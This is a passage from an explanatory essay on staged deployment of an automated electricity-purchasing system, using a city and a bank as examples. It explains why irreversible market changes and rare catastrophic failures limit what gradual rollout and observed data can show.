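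Each stage also needs a minimum length, because a response can take a year to appear, as it did at the German petrol stations. In France, a study that ended after eight months would have found a benefit that was gone by the twelfth month. If traders are as slow to respond as the petrol stations were, six stages would take the city more than six years, while the software's developers may replace the AI model every few months. If a new version buys differently, traders have something new to learn, and the evidence from the old version no longer fully applies.

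The expiry date is necessary because fuel prices, competitors and regulations change even when the buyer does not. A sensitivity measured in a year with plenty of spare generating capacity may be far too low for a year with little.

### Changes that cannot be undone and harms too rare to observe

Gradual deployment relies on the ability to go back. If the loss rises too much, the bank can lower its cutoff again, and future applicants will face the old rule. But if the city's purchases drive an evening power station out of business, returning to 100 megawatts will not reopen it. The earlier setting was safe in a market that included the power station and may be unsafe in one without it. A stopping rule based on prices could also trigger too late, because the owner may decide to close the station before prices move unusually. For changes like this, the engineers would have to watch for the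 decision itself, for instance by requiring notice of planned closures before each new stage.

The method also requires losses small enough to tolerate while collecting data. A bank can learn from thousands of defaults because each one costs it little. But the city's specification allows a chance of less than 1 in 10,000 per year of running short of power or exceeding the budget. The city would need about 30,000 years without a single failure to support that figure with 95% confidence from observation alone. A thousand cities in separate markets would still need 30 years, during which neither the system nor the markets could change. If one failure would be a catastrophe, deployment would provide no informative observation until the catastrophe that the licence was supposed to prevent had happened.

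Engineers can count milder events instead, such as nights when reserves fall below a warning level. These are frequent enough to measure within a stage, and a sudden increase would be a good reason to stop the deployment. But to estimate the probability of a blackout from this count, the engineers need to know how often a night with low reserves ends in one. They take that ratio from the world model, and the response can change it. If power stations stop keeping spare capacity because they expect the city's batteries to cover every shortfall, nights with low reserves could remain as rare as before but become more likely to end in a blackout.
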